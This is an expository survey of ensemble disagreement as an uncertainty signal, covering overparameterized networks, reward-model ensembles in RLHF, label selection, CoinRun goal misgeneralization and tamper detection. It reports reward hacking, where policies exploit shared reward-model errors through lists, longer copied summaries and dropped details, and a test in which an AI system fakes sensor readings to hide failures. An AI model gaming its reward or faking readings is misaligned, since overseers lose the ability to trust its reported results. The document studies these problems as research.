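Engineers can also get diversity by combining networks of different designs, without a special training term. From a pool of 304 trained networks, Abe and colleagues assembled 1,477 mixed ensembles, each from networks of similar quality, and compared them with 25 single-design ensembles. When the members were equally good, the mixed ensembles did slightly better. But the best ensembles overall consisted of the strongest networks, which made nearly the same predictions. This was also true on corrupted ImageNet pictures and on CINIC-10.

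Random forests, which are ensembles of decision trees, behaved in the opposite way, and the best forest was the most diverse. Tests on a simpler kind of classifier showed that the behavior changes once the ensemble's members can fit every training example. As the researchers made the members wider, diversity rose up to that point and then fell. The ensemble kept improving, at first because its members became more diverse and later because each member became better.

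Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, explain the second phase for a simple model. Each member has D fixed, randomly drawn features, and training adjusts only the weights that combine them, as in a neural network where only the last layer learns. If D is larger than the number of training examples N, many settings of these weights fit the data perfectly. Training that starts from zero weights finds the smallest such setting.

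Under mild assumptions, the average of infinitely many of these members equals the function that a single member with infinitely many features would learn. The members' variance at an input is therefore the average squared difference between a member's prediction and the infinitely wide model's. This variance measures how much a member's prediction would change if the member were much larger, but it doesn't directly measure how much the prediction would change with more data.

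In one special case the variance also has a Bayesian meaning. If the features behave like independent draws from a Gaussian process, the members' variance at an input x is

posterior variance at x × ‖h‖² / (D − N − 1),

where ‖h‖² is the squared size of the infinitely wide model's function h, a measure that grows when the function has to bend more to fit the labels. The members then disagree most on the same inputs as the Gaussian process would mark as uncertain. The amount of disagreement is another matter. With six training examples, going from 200 features to 2,000 changes the denominator from 193 to 1,993, so the variance falls to about a tenth, although nobody has learned anything new about the problem.

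In Dern and colleagues' example with six training points and ReLU features, which are closer to those of real networks, the variance across ensemble members and the Gaussian process's variance rose and fell in noticeably different places. The theory covers squared error with little or no weight penalty, and real networks, unlike the models it covers, learn their features. It therefore explains the tendency better than it predicts the size of the effect.

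*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) analyses what happens without the starting point at zero. If the training objective allows only one solution, disagreement shrinks to zero as training continues, however many members there are, but the uncertainty about the problem stays the same. If the objective leaves some directions free, the starting weights act as an unplanned prior. In the earlier example with two weights, starting values with a standard deviation of 0.1 would give the second weight a variance of 0.01 instead of the correct 1.

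### Large networks as hidden ensembles

Kirsch proposes another reason why large networks agree. A wide layer adds up the outputs of many units, so a large network may already work like an average over many smaller predictors. Random differences between these predictors would cancel inside each ensemble member, so the members would differ less from one another.

The effect is easy to produce with explicit ensembles. If independent predictions each have a variance of 0.12, the average of 12 has a variance of 0.01. Kirsch trained 24 networks on CIFAR-10 and treated groups of them as single ensemble members. As the groups grew from one network to 12, the disagreement between groups on pictures of house numbers shrank, and the AUROC for detecting those pictures slowly fell. The networks within each group still disagreed, but comparing the groups' averages does not measure that disagreement.

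Kirsch found a similar trend with single networks. In ensembles of ten simple networks trained on handwritten digits, wider networks were about as accurate as narrower ones but disagreed less, both on digits and on pictures of clothes. Kirsch then searched one of the widest networks for ten smaller networks that fitted the training labels while using different parts of it. These disagreed nearly as much as ten separately trained networks. This is consistent with a hidden ensemble inside the wide network. But as Kirsch acknowledges, the search favoured different parts, so the result does not prove that averaging caused the wide networks to agree.

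Kirsch also points to the theory of infinitely wide networks, in which members with different starting weights can end up computing the same function, but only if their outputs before training are zero or negligible. In the analysis by He and colleagues, each member keeps part of the random function it started with, and members still disagree away from the training data at any width. Agreement among very large networks therefore depends partly on how engineers initialize them.

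### Less disagreement can still be informative

Less disagreement does not always make an ensemble worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs. In Kirsch's experiment on digits, members disagreed less as the networks got wider, but the AUROC for recognising clothes as unfamiliar rose slightly. Ranking inputs by disagreement still works if disagreement shrinks more on familiar inputs than on unfamiliar ones. A fixed alarm threshold could fail, however, because disagreement among larger networks might never reach it.

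Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how fast disagreement shrinks as language models grow. They compared models that differed in random seed or, in one family, training recipe. Disagreement fell in proportion to N^−γ, where N is now the number of parameters and γ was between about 0.08 and 0.20. The error that members shared fell faster. In a family trained on the Dolma text collection, the exponents were 0.152 for disagreement and 0.256 for shared error, so a tenfold increase in size would reduce disagreement by about 30% and shared error by about 45%.

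By this estimate, larger models disagree less, but their disagreement accounts for more of the remaining error. The estimate depends on how much of the text no model can predict, which nobody knows exactly. The decline in disagreement does not depend on that amount.

The researchers also tested whether disagreement shows where a model is wrong. The true probabilities of the next word are unknown, so they used a stronger model's predictions instead. For the largest models in four public families, disagreement explained 27% to 54% of the variation in error between passages, while a single model's entropy explained 10% to 27%. In much smaller models that read text character by character, entropy predicted error better at every size. The test does not count mistakes that the stronger model shares with the ensemble, so disagreement may look more reliable than it is.

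Most of these ensembles had a higher loss than one larger model with the same total number of parameters. The gap narrowed as model size increased, and Ravanbakhsh and colleagues predict that ensembles will eventually do better. However, their estimate of the size at which a pair of Pythia models would overtake the single larger model ranges from about 3 trillion to 1,600 trillion parameters per model in the pair. Some ensembles already did better than a single model on specialised material such as chess games, sheet music and computer-checked proofs, where their members disagreed more.

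Members can also agree too much for reasons other than model size. Graph neural networks, which handle data such as readings from linked road sensors, combine each point's value with those of its neighbours. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found that this smoothing makes separately trained members learn nearly the same function. In classification, their disagreement rarely exceeded a tenth of its possible maximum. When the inputs changed and errors grew, an ensemble improved the negative log-likelihood by less than 3% over a single network. On one set of traffic data, a Gaussian process with much more epistemic uncertainty scored better, so the members agreed more than was justified by the data.

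## Do these methods work on large pretrained models and reward models?

To build a large language model for a particular task, engineers usually take a pretrained network, which has already learned to predict text, and fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of examples. Ensemble members made from one pretrained network start with the same features and the same mistakes, and fine-tuning may not change either much. Pretraining each member separately would give more varied features, but pretraining is the most expensive step.

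Much of the work on this problem concerns reward models. A reward model is a network that learns to predict which of two responses people prefer. Engineers then use its scores to train another model, called the policy. If the reward model gives two responses the scores r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

1 / (1 + exp(r₂ − r₁)).

Scores of 2 and 1 therefore mean a probability of about 0.73. As the policy trains, its responses change, and the reward model must score text unlike anything that people compared. If it overrates some kind of text, the policy learns to produce more of it. Researchers call this reward hacking. An ensemble of reward models could reveal this if its members disagreed about the overrated responses.

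Members' raw scores can also differ by a constant that doesn't affect the preferences they predict. For example, a member that scores two responses 7 and 6 predicts the same preference as one that scores them 2 and 1. Researchers avoid counting this offset as disagreement either by comparing predicted probabilities or by training every member to keep its scores centred on zero.

### Making members differ cheaply

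The ensemble that needs the fewest computing resources is one pretrained network with several heads, each of which turns the network's features into a score. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports that ten separate copies of a reward model with about two billion parameters take roughly 90 gigabytes, while one copy with ten heads takes 9.34 gigabytes. The ten heads have 20,480 trainable parameters in total, but they all rely on the same features.

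Low-rank adapters let members change the features as well. A layer of the pretrained network multiplies its input by a weight matrix W. Each member keeps W fixed and adds BA to it, where A and B are smaller matrices that the member trains. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the adapter has rank 8, W contains about 16.8 million numbers, while A and B together contain 65,536. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), an earlier comparison found ensembles of adapters more effective against reward hacking than ensembles of linear heads.

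Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, found that adapters with different random starting values still gave poor uncertainty estimates. They therefore stack the A tables of all members into one table and reward a high value of

nuclear norm / Frobenius norm.

The nuclear norm is the sum of the stacked table's singular values, which measure the table's size along each independent direction. The Frobenius norm measures its overall size. The ratio of the nuclear norm to the Frobenius norm is 1 if two members both have the single row (1, 0), and rises to 1.41 if one has (1, 0) and the other has (0, 1).

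Like repulsion in weight space, this term compares weights, so members with different A tables can still give the same scores. The rest of the loss compares human preferences with the members' average score, so the members' offsets can cancel out, as in other forms of joint training.

Zhai and colleagues compared ensembles of five adapters with a single fully fine-tuned model. On human preferences between chatbot responses, a model with seven billion parameters predicted 68.5% of choices correctly when fully fine-tuned, 71.0% with an ensemble of ordinary adapters and 72.0% with the diversity term added. On summaries labeled by a larger reward model, a much smaller model reached 69.4% when fully fine-tuned and 69.7% with either ensemble. The paper also reports calibration errors, but they are all close to 0.5, which is so high for models with about 70% accuracy that the differences are hard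 to interpret.

The researchers then subtracted a multiple of the members' standard deviation from their average score while training the policy. Without this penalty, the larger reward model's scores for the summarization policy eventually fell, even though the policy's own reward kept rising. The penalty eliminated this decline. The members' disagreement therefore contained some useful information about error, although a model rather than a person judged what counted as an error. Zhai and colleagues also warn that the penalty may discourage good but unfamiliar responses.

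Epistemic neural networks generalise ensembles. They take an extra input z, the epistemic index, and each value of z gives a different but plausible reward function. In the simplest version, z is the number of an ensemble member. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, built a larger version on a language model with nine billion parameters. They added 100 small networks with fixed random weights and 100 small trainable ones. Each member's score includes the output of one fixed network and one trainable network, as in randomized prior functions. All the additions increased the number of parameters by less than 5%.

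### Choosing which comparisons to label

Collecting human preferences is slow, so engineers want to ask people only about the most informative pairs of responses. This is an exploration problem, and even fairly arbitrary disagreement among ensemble members can be useful because a label soon corrects it.

The first results were discouraging. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) made copies of a pretrained model with 417 million parameters, gave each copy a new random final layer, and fine-tuned each copy on a resample of human comparisons between summaries. At each step, they drew 16 comparisons and revealed the human label for the one the members disagreed on most. After 4,096 labels, the ensemble predicted human choices no better than one trained on randomly chosen comparisons.

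To find out why, Gleave and Irving trained one model on all the human labels and treated its predictions as the truth. The rank correlation between an ensemble's disagreement and its error was at most 0.36. They suspected that the members were too similar because all came from one pretrained model. They also noted that choosing among existing comparisons might understate the benefit, since newly generated responses could make more informative pairs.

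Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, did generate new responses. They placed ten small networks on top of Gemini Nano, a language model whose own weights stayed fixed, and pulled each network towards its starting weights, which is a form of anchoring. For each question, Gemini Nano wrote 100 responses. The researchers then compared several ways to choose the two that a simulated person would judge:

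- **Passive choice** takes two responses at random.
- **Boltzmann exploration** uses a single reward model and favours responses with high scores.
- **Infomax** takes the pair on which the members' predicted preferences vary most.
- **Double Thompson sampling** picks a member at random and takes its highest-scoring response, then does the same with another random draw until it has two different responses.

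Double Thompson sampling matched the result of 30,000 passively collected labels with only about a tenth as many. It also did much better than Boltzmann exploration, the best method without uncertainty estimates. Infomax did very well at first but later fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it kept selecting responses that were already known to be poor. Ensemble members may give a poor response different scores, but labeling it is of little use if none of them scores it highest.

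Asghari and colleagues went further by updating the policy as well as the reward model after every 64 labels. For each prompt, the policy generated 16 responses, which form 120 pairs. The program chose the pair for which the predicted preferences of the ensemble's 100 members had the highest variance. This avoided labeling pairs that every member predicted to be evenly matched.

With fewer than 20,000 labels, this method matched an ordinary procedure that collected 200,000 labels before training the policy. The comparison overstates what disagreement contributed, because the method also benefited from continuous updates and a change that kept training stable. Continuous updates without disagreement also beat the ordinary procedure, but did less well than the full method. The researchers project a thousandfold saving at a million labels, extrapolating from much smaller experiments.

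In one of their examples, a prompt asked whether a comment about the water in vegetables was positive or negative. The ensemble members disagreed least about the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." and most about "positive" and "Neutral." The ensemble had not yet learned from any preferences, so its heads were still random. The pretrained network presumably represents responses with the same meaning in similar ways, so random heads give them similar scores. The heads' disagreement thus reflected a difference in meaning, but not which answer was right.

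Both of these studies simulated human judges with a reward model based on a larger language model. Dwaracherla and colleagues' simulator matched real human choices on about 75% of comparisons about helpfulness. The simulators also judged the final results, so a policy that exploited a simulator's mistakes would have scored well. Gleave and Irving used human labels and found no benefit, but their ensembles, models and ways of choosing questions were different too. The three studies therefore do not establish how much human labeling could be avoided by using disagreement to choose questions.

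### Errors that every reward model makes

When an ensemble guides a policy, its members need to disagree about responses that some of them overrate, or at least give those responses a low average score.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested whether separate pretraining makes this more likely. At each size, they pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, which also determined the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each model five times for each task, with different seeds, to get 25 reward models per task and size. The largest had three billion parameters.

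On new pairs of summaries from the same source as the training data, the largest reward models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 summaries, they chose different ones more than half the time. Models with the same pretraining agreed more and tended to overrate one another's choices.

The researchers averaged the scores of five reward models at a time to choose among a policy's summaries. They then used a larger reward model to compare the chosen summaries with the policy's ordinary ones.

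| Reward models used to choose summaries | Share judged better than ordinary summaries |
|---|---|
| One model, on average | 85.3% |
| Five, same pretraining and different fine-tuning | 87.3% |
| Five, different pretraining | 90% |

Separate pretraining improved results more than separate fine-tuning. The larger reward model was trained on the same human preferences as the others, so it could make the same errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated the test using a language model not trained on those preferences as the judge. With 64 summaries to choose from, separate pretraining again gave a significantly better result. On chatbot responses, both kinds of ensemble beat single models, but the difference between them was not significant.

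Most of the gain came from averaging the members' scores. Subtracting their standard deviation from the average helped slightly with smaller models on summaries, but the plain average was usually the best choice or close to it. The subtraction should have helped more if the members had disagreed on most of the overrated responses.

Eisenstein and colleagues also looked for changes in the policies' responses that no ensemble had prevented:

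- **Lists.** Only about 8% of the chatbot responses in the human comparisons were lists, whether people had preferred or rejected them. After training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's responses were lists. Training against three of the five members separately had the same effect.
- **Length and copying.** Summaries became twice as long, and so did the longest passage they copied from the original. People had preferred slightly longer summaries with slightly more copying, but training greatly exaggerated both tendencies.
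- **Missing details.** When the reward was for factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Every member rewarded this, and separate pretraining gave little advantage.

In the first case, the human labels gave no reason to favour lists, yet all the members rewarded them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the policy moves towards responses so unlike the training data that all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Induced disagreement is meant to prevent this failure, and using different pretraining seeds was not enough to do so. Members pretrained on the same kind of text and fine-tuned on the same comparisons may learn the same shortcuts.

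### How many independent judges is an ensemble worth?

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out what such shared errors cost. Suppose J reward models have errors of equal variance, and the average correlation between two members' errors is ρ. Their average score then has the same error variance as the average of

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent models. In one of their tests, ensembles of four models were worth only about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, no number of extra members would be worth more than 1.8 independent ones. These figures may be too pessimistic, because the researchers measured errors against another learned model, and any mistake in that model looks like an error that all the others share.

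A policy that searches for high scores makes shared errors more harmful. If it chooses the best-scoring of K responses, the expected overrating of its choice is at most

√(2v ln K),

where v is a bound on the spread of the average score's error, equal to its variance if the error is normal. (The formula leaves out errors that are the same for every response to a prompt, since these do not affect the choice.) With 32 responses and members whose errors have a variance of 1, the bound is 2.6 for a single model, 1.3 for four independent models and 2.1 for four models with a correlation of 0.56. The bound rises slowly with the number of responses, but it never stops rising.

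Afrin and Shihab also prove that the members' scores alone, like the variance of predictions, cannot reveal the shared part of the members' error. Detecting it requires outside evidence, such as a human judgement or a known correct answer.

The evidence covers one task, school mathematics problems with known answers. A small language model wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and five reward models chose among them. On 120 test problems, choosing by the average score of all five led to a correct solution 10.0% of the time. Subtracting disagreement from the average gave 10.8%, and using the single best model gave 7.5%, but neither differed reliably from the average alone. About 37% of the problems had at least one correct solution among the 32, so the ensemble usually failed to choose a correct solution when one was available. Across all possible choices of members, five models chose a correct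 solution 2.8 percentage points more often than one, with an uncertainty interval from 0.3 to 5.8. The test is narrow because the solutions came from a single weak model that rarely succeeded, but it gave no sign that disagreement predicted mistakes well.

According to *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026), as such ensembles grow, a policy trained on their average score approaches the best possible policy if the members' errors cancel out. If the members share a bias, it approaches the policy that best satisfies the biased average. The paper offers this as an explanation of Eisenstein and colleagues' results.

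Another recent approach uses disagreement to vary the policy's responses. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a policy to divide its responses among those that different plausible reward functions rate best. On math problems scored by an ensemble of noisy judges, this worked better than using the lowest score or subtracting the standard deviation. It hedges only against errors that the judges don't share.

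### The CoinRun game

In the experiments on reward models, the alternative interpretations of human preferences were hard to name in advance. The alternatives are clearer in the video game CoinRun, where the player starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding monsters and other obstacles. In the training levels, the coin is always at the far right, so every reward could be for reaching the coin or for reaching the far right of the level.

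| Position of the player | "Reach the coin" | "Reach the right end" | In the training levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| At neither | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| At both | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| At the coin only | 1 | 0 | No |
| At the right end only | 0 | 1 | No |

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained programs on these levels and then moved the coin. The programs still avoided obstacles skilfully, but they often missed the coin and ran to the end of the level.

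Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*. Their standard program reached a randomly placed coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A program that always moved right reached it in 55.50%, so the standard program probably picked up most of its coins by accident. In one level it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it.

The researchers then learned both readings of the reward in four steps:

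1. They let a program explore 50 levels with randomly placed coins and recorded the first 50 moments of each, without any rewards.
2. They trained two reward functions that agreed with the rewards in the training levels but differed on the new recordings. One function turned out to reward the coin and the other the right end.
3. A person looked at one high-scoring picture for each function and chose the one that showed the intended goal.
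4. They trained the program further in the new levels, with the chosen function as its reward.

This program reached the coin in 71.70% of the test levels. Another version skipped the human choice and maximised the average of the two functions, and it reached the coin in 65.42%. Averaging works here, unlike with the cow on sand, because a player can collect the coin and then go to the right end.

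Disagreement therefore produced the two candidates but gave no reason to prefer the coin. A person had to make that one choice, which was easy because each function matched an idea people could recognise in a picture. The method also needed recordings in which the coin was away from the right end. Armstrong and colleagues did not report how well a program trained on the true reward in the new levels would do, so it is unclear how many of the remaining failures were due to the wrong goal and how many to the obstacles.

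Engineers who control the training levels can remove the ambiguity more simply, without an ensemble, by including a few labelled exceptions to the pattern. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that placing the coin at random within the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough for the program to learn to collect coins anywhere.

### From the game to language models

Daniels and colleagues, who include several of the CoinRun researchers, later published the method and tried it on language models. With two heads, the method selects the unlabelled inputs on which the heads already seem most likely to disagree, and trains them to disagree more confidently on those inputs only. An engineer sets the minimum share of inputs on which the heads must differ. If that minimum is higher than the true share of ambiguous inputs, the method forces the heads to disagree on some inputs where the right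 answer is clear.

One such method was tested on detecting tampered measurements. In the labelled examples, the sensor readings always match the real outcome, whether success or failure. In about 10% of the unlabelled examples, an AI system has faked the readings to hide a failure. One head should learn to predict the readings and the other the real outcome.

The test used language models with 350 million and one billion parameters. In one of the two tasks, the method came within about a percentage point of the best alternative, which had an AUROC of 0.985 for telling real successes from faked ones. In the other, it did much better than the simpler methods but worse than the best alternative, which reached 0.961. The best alternative also used the readings of individual sensors, which Daniels and colleagues ignored.

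This is stronger evidence than agreement with a simulated person, because the real outcomes were known and the heads differed where the readings were wrong. But the researchers relied on knowing that success is faked only when the real outcome is a failure. They therefore trained the heads to disagree in only one direction, with the readings showing success and the real outcome being failure. This also determined in advance which head to believe. Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that, as with D-BAT, heads may learn to disagree by using unrelated features.
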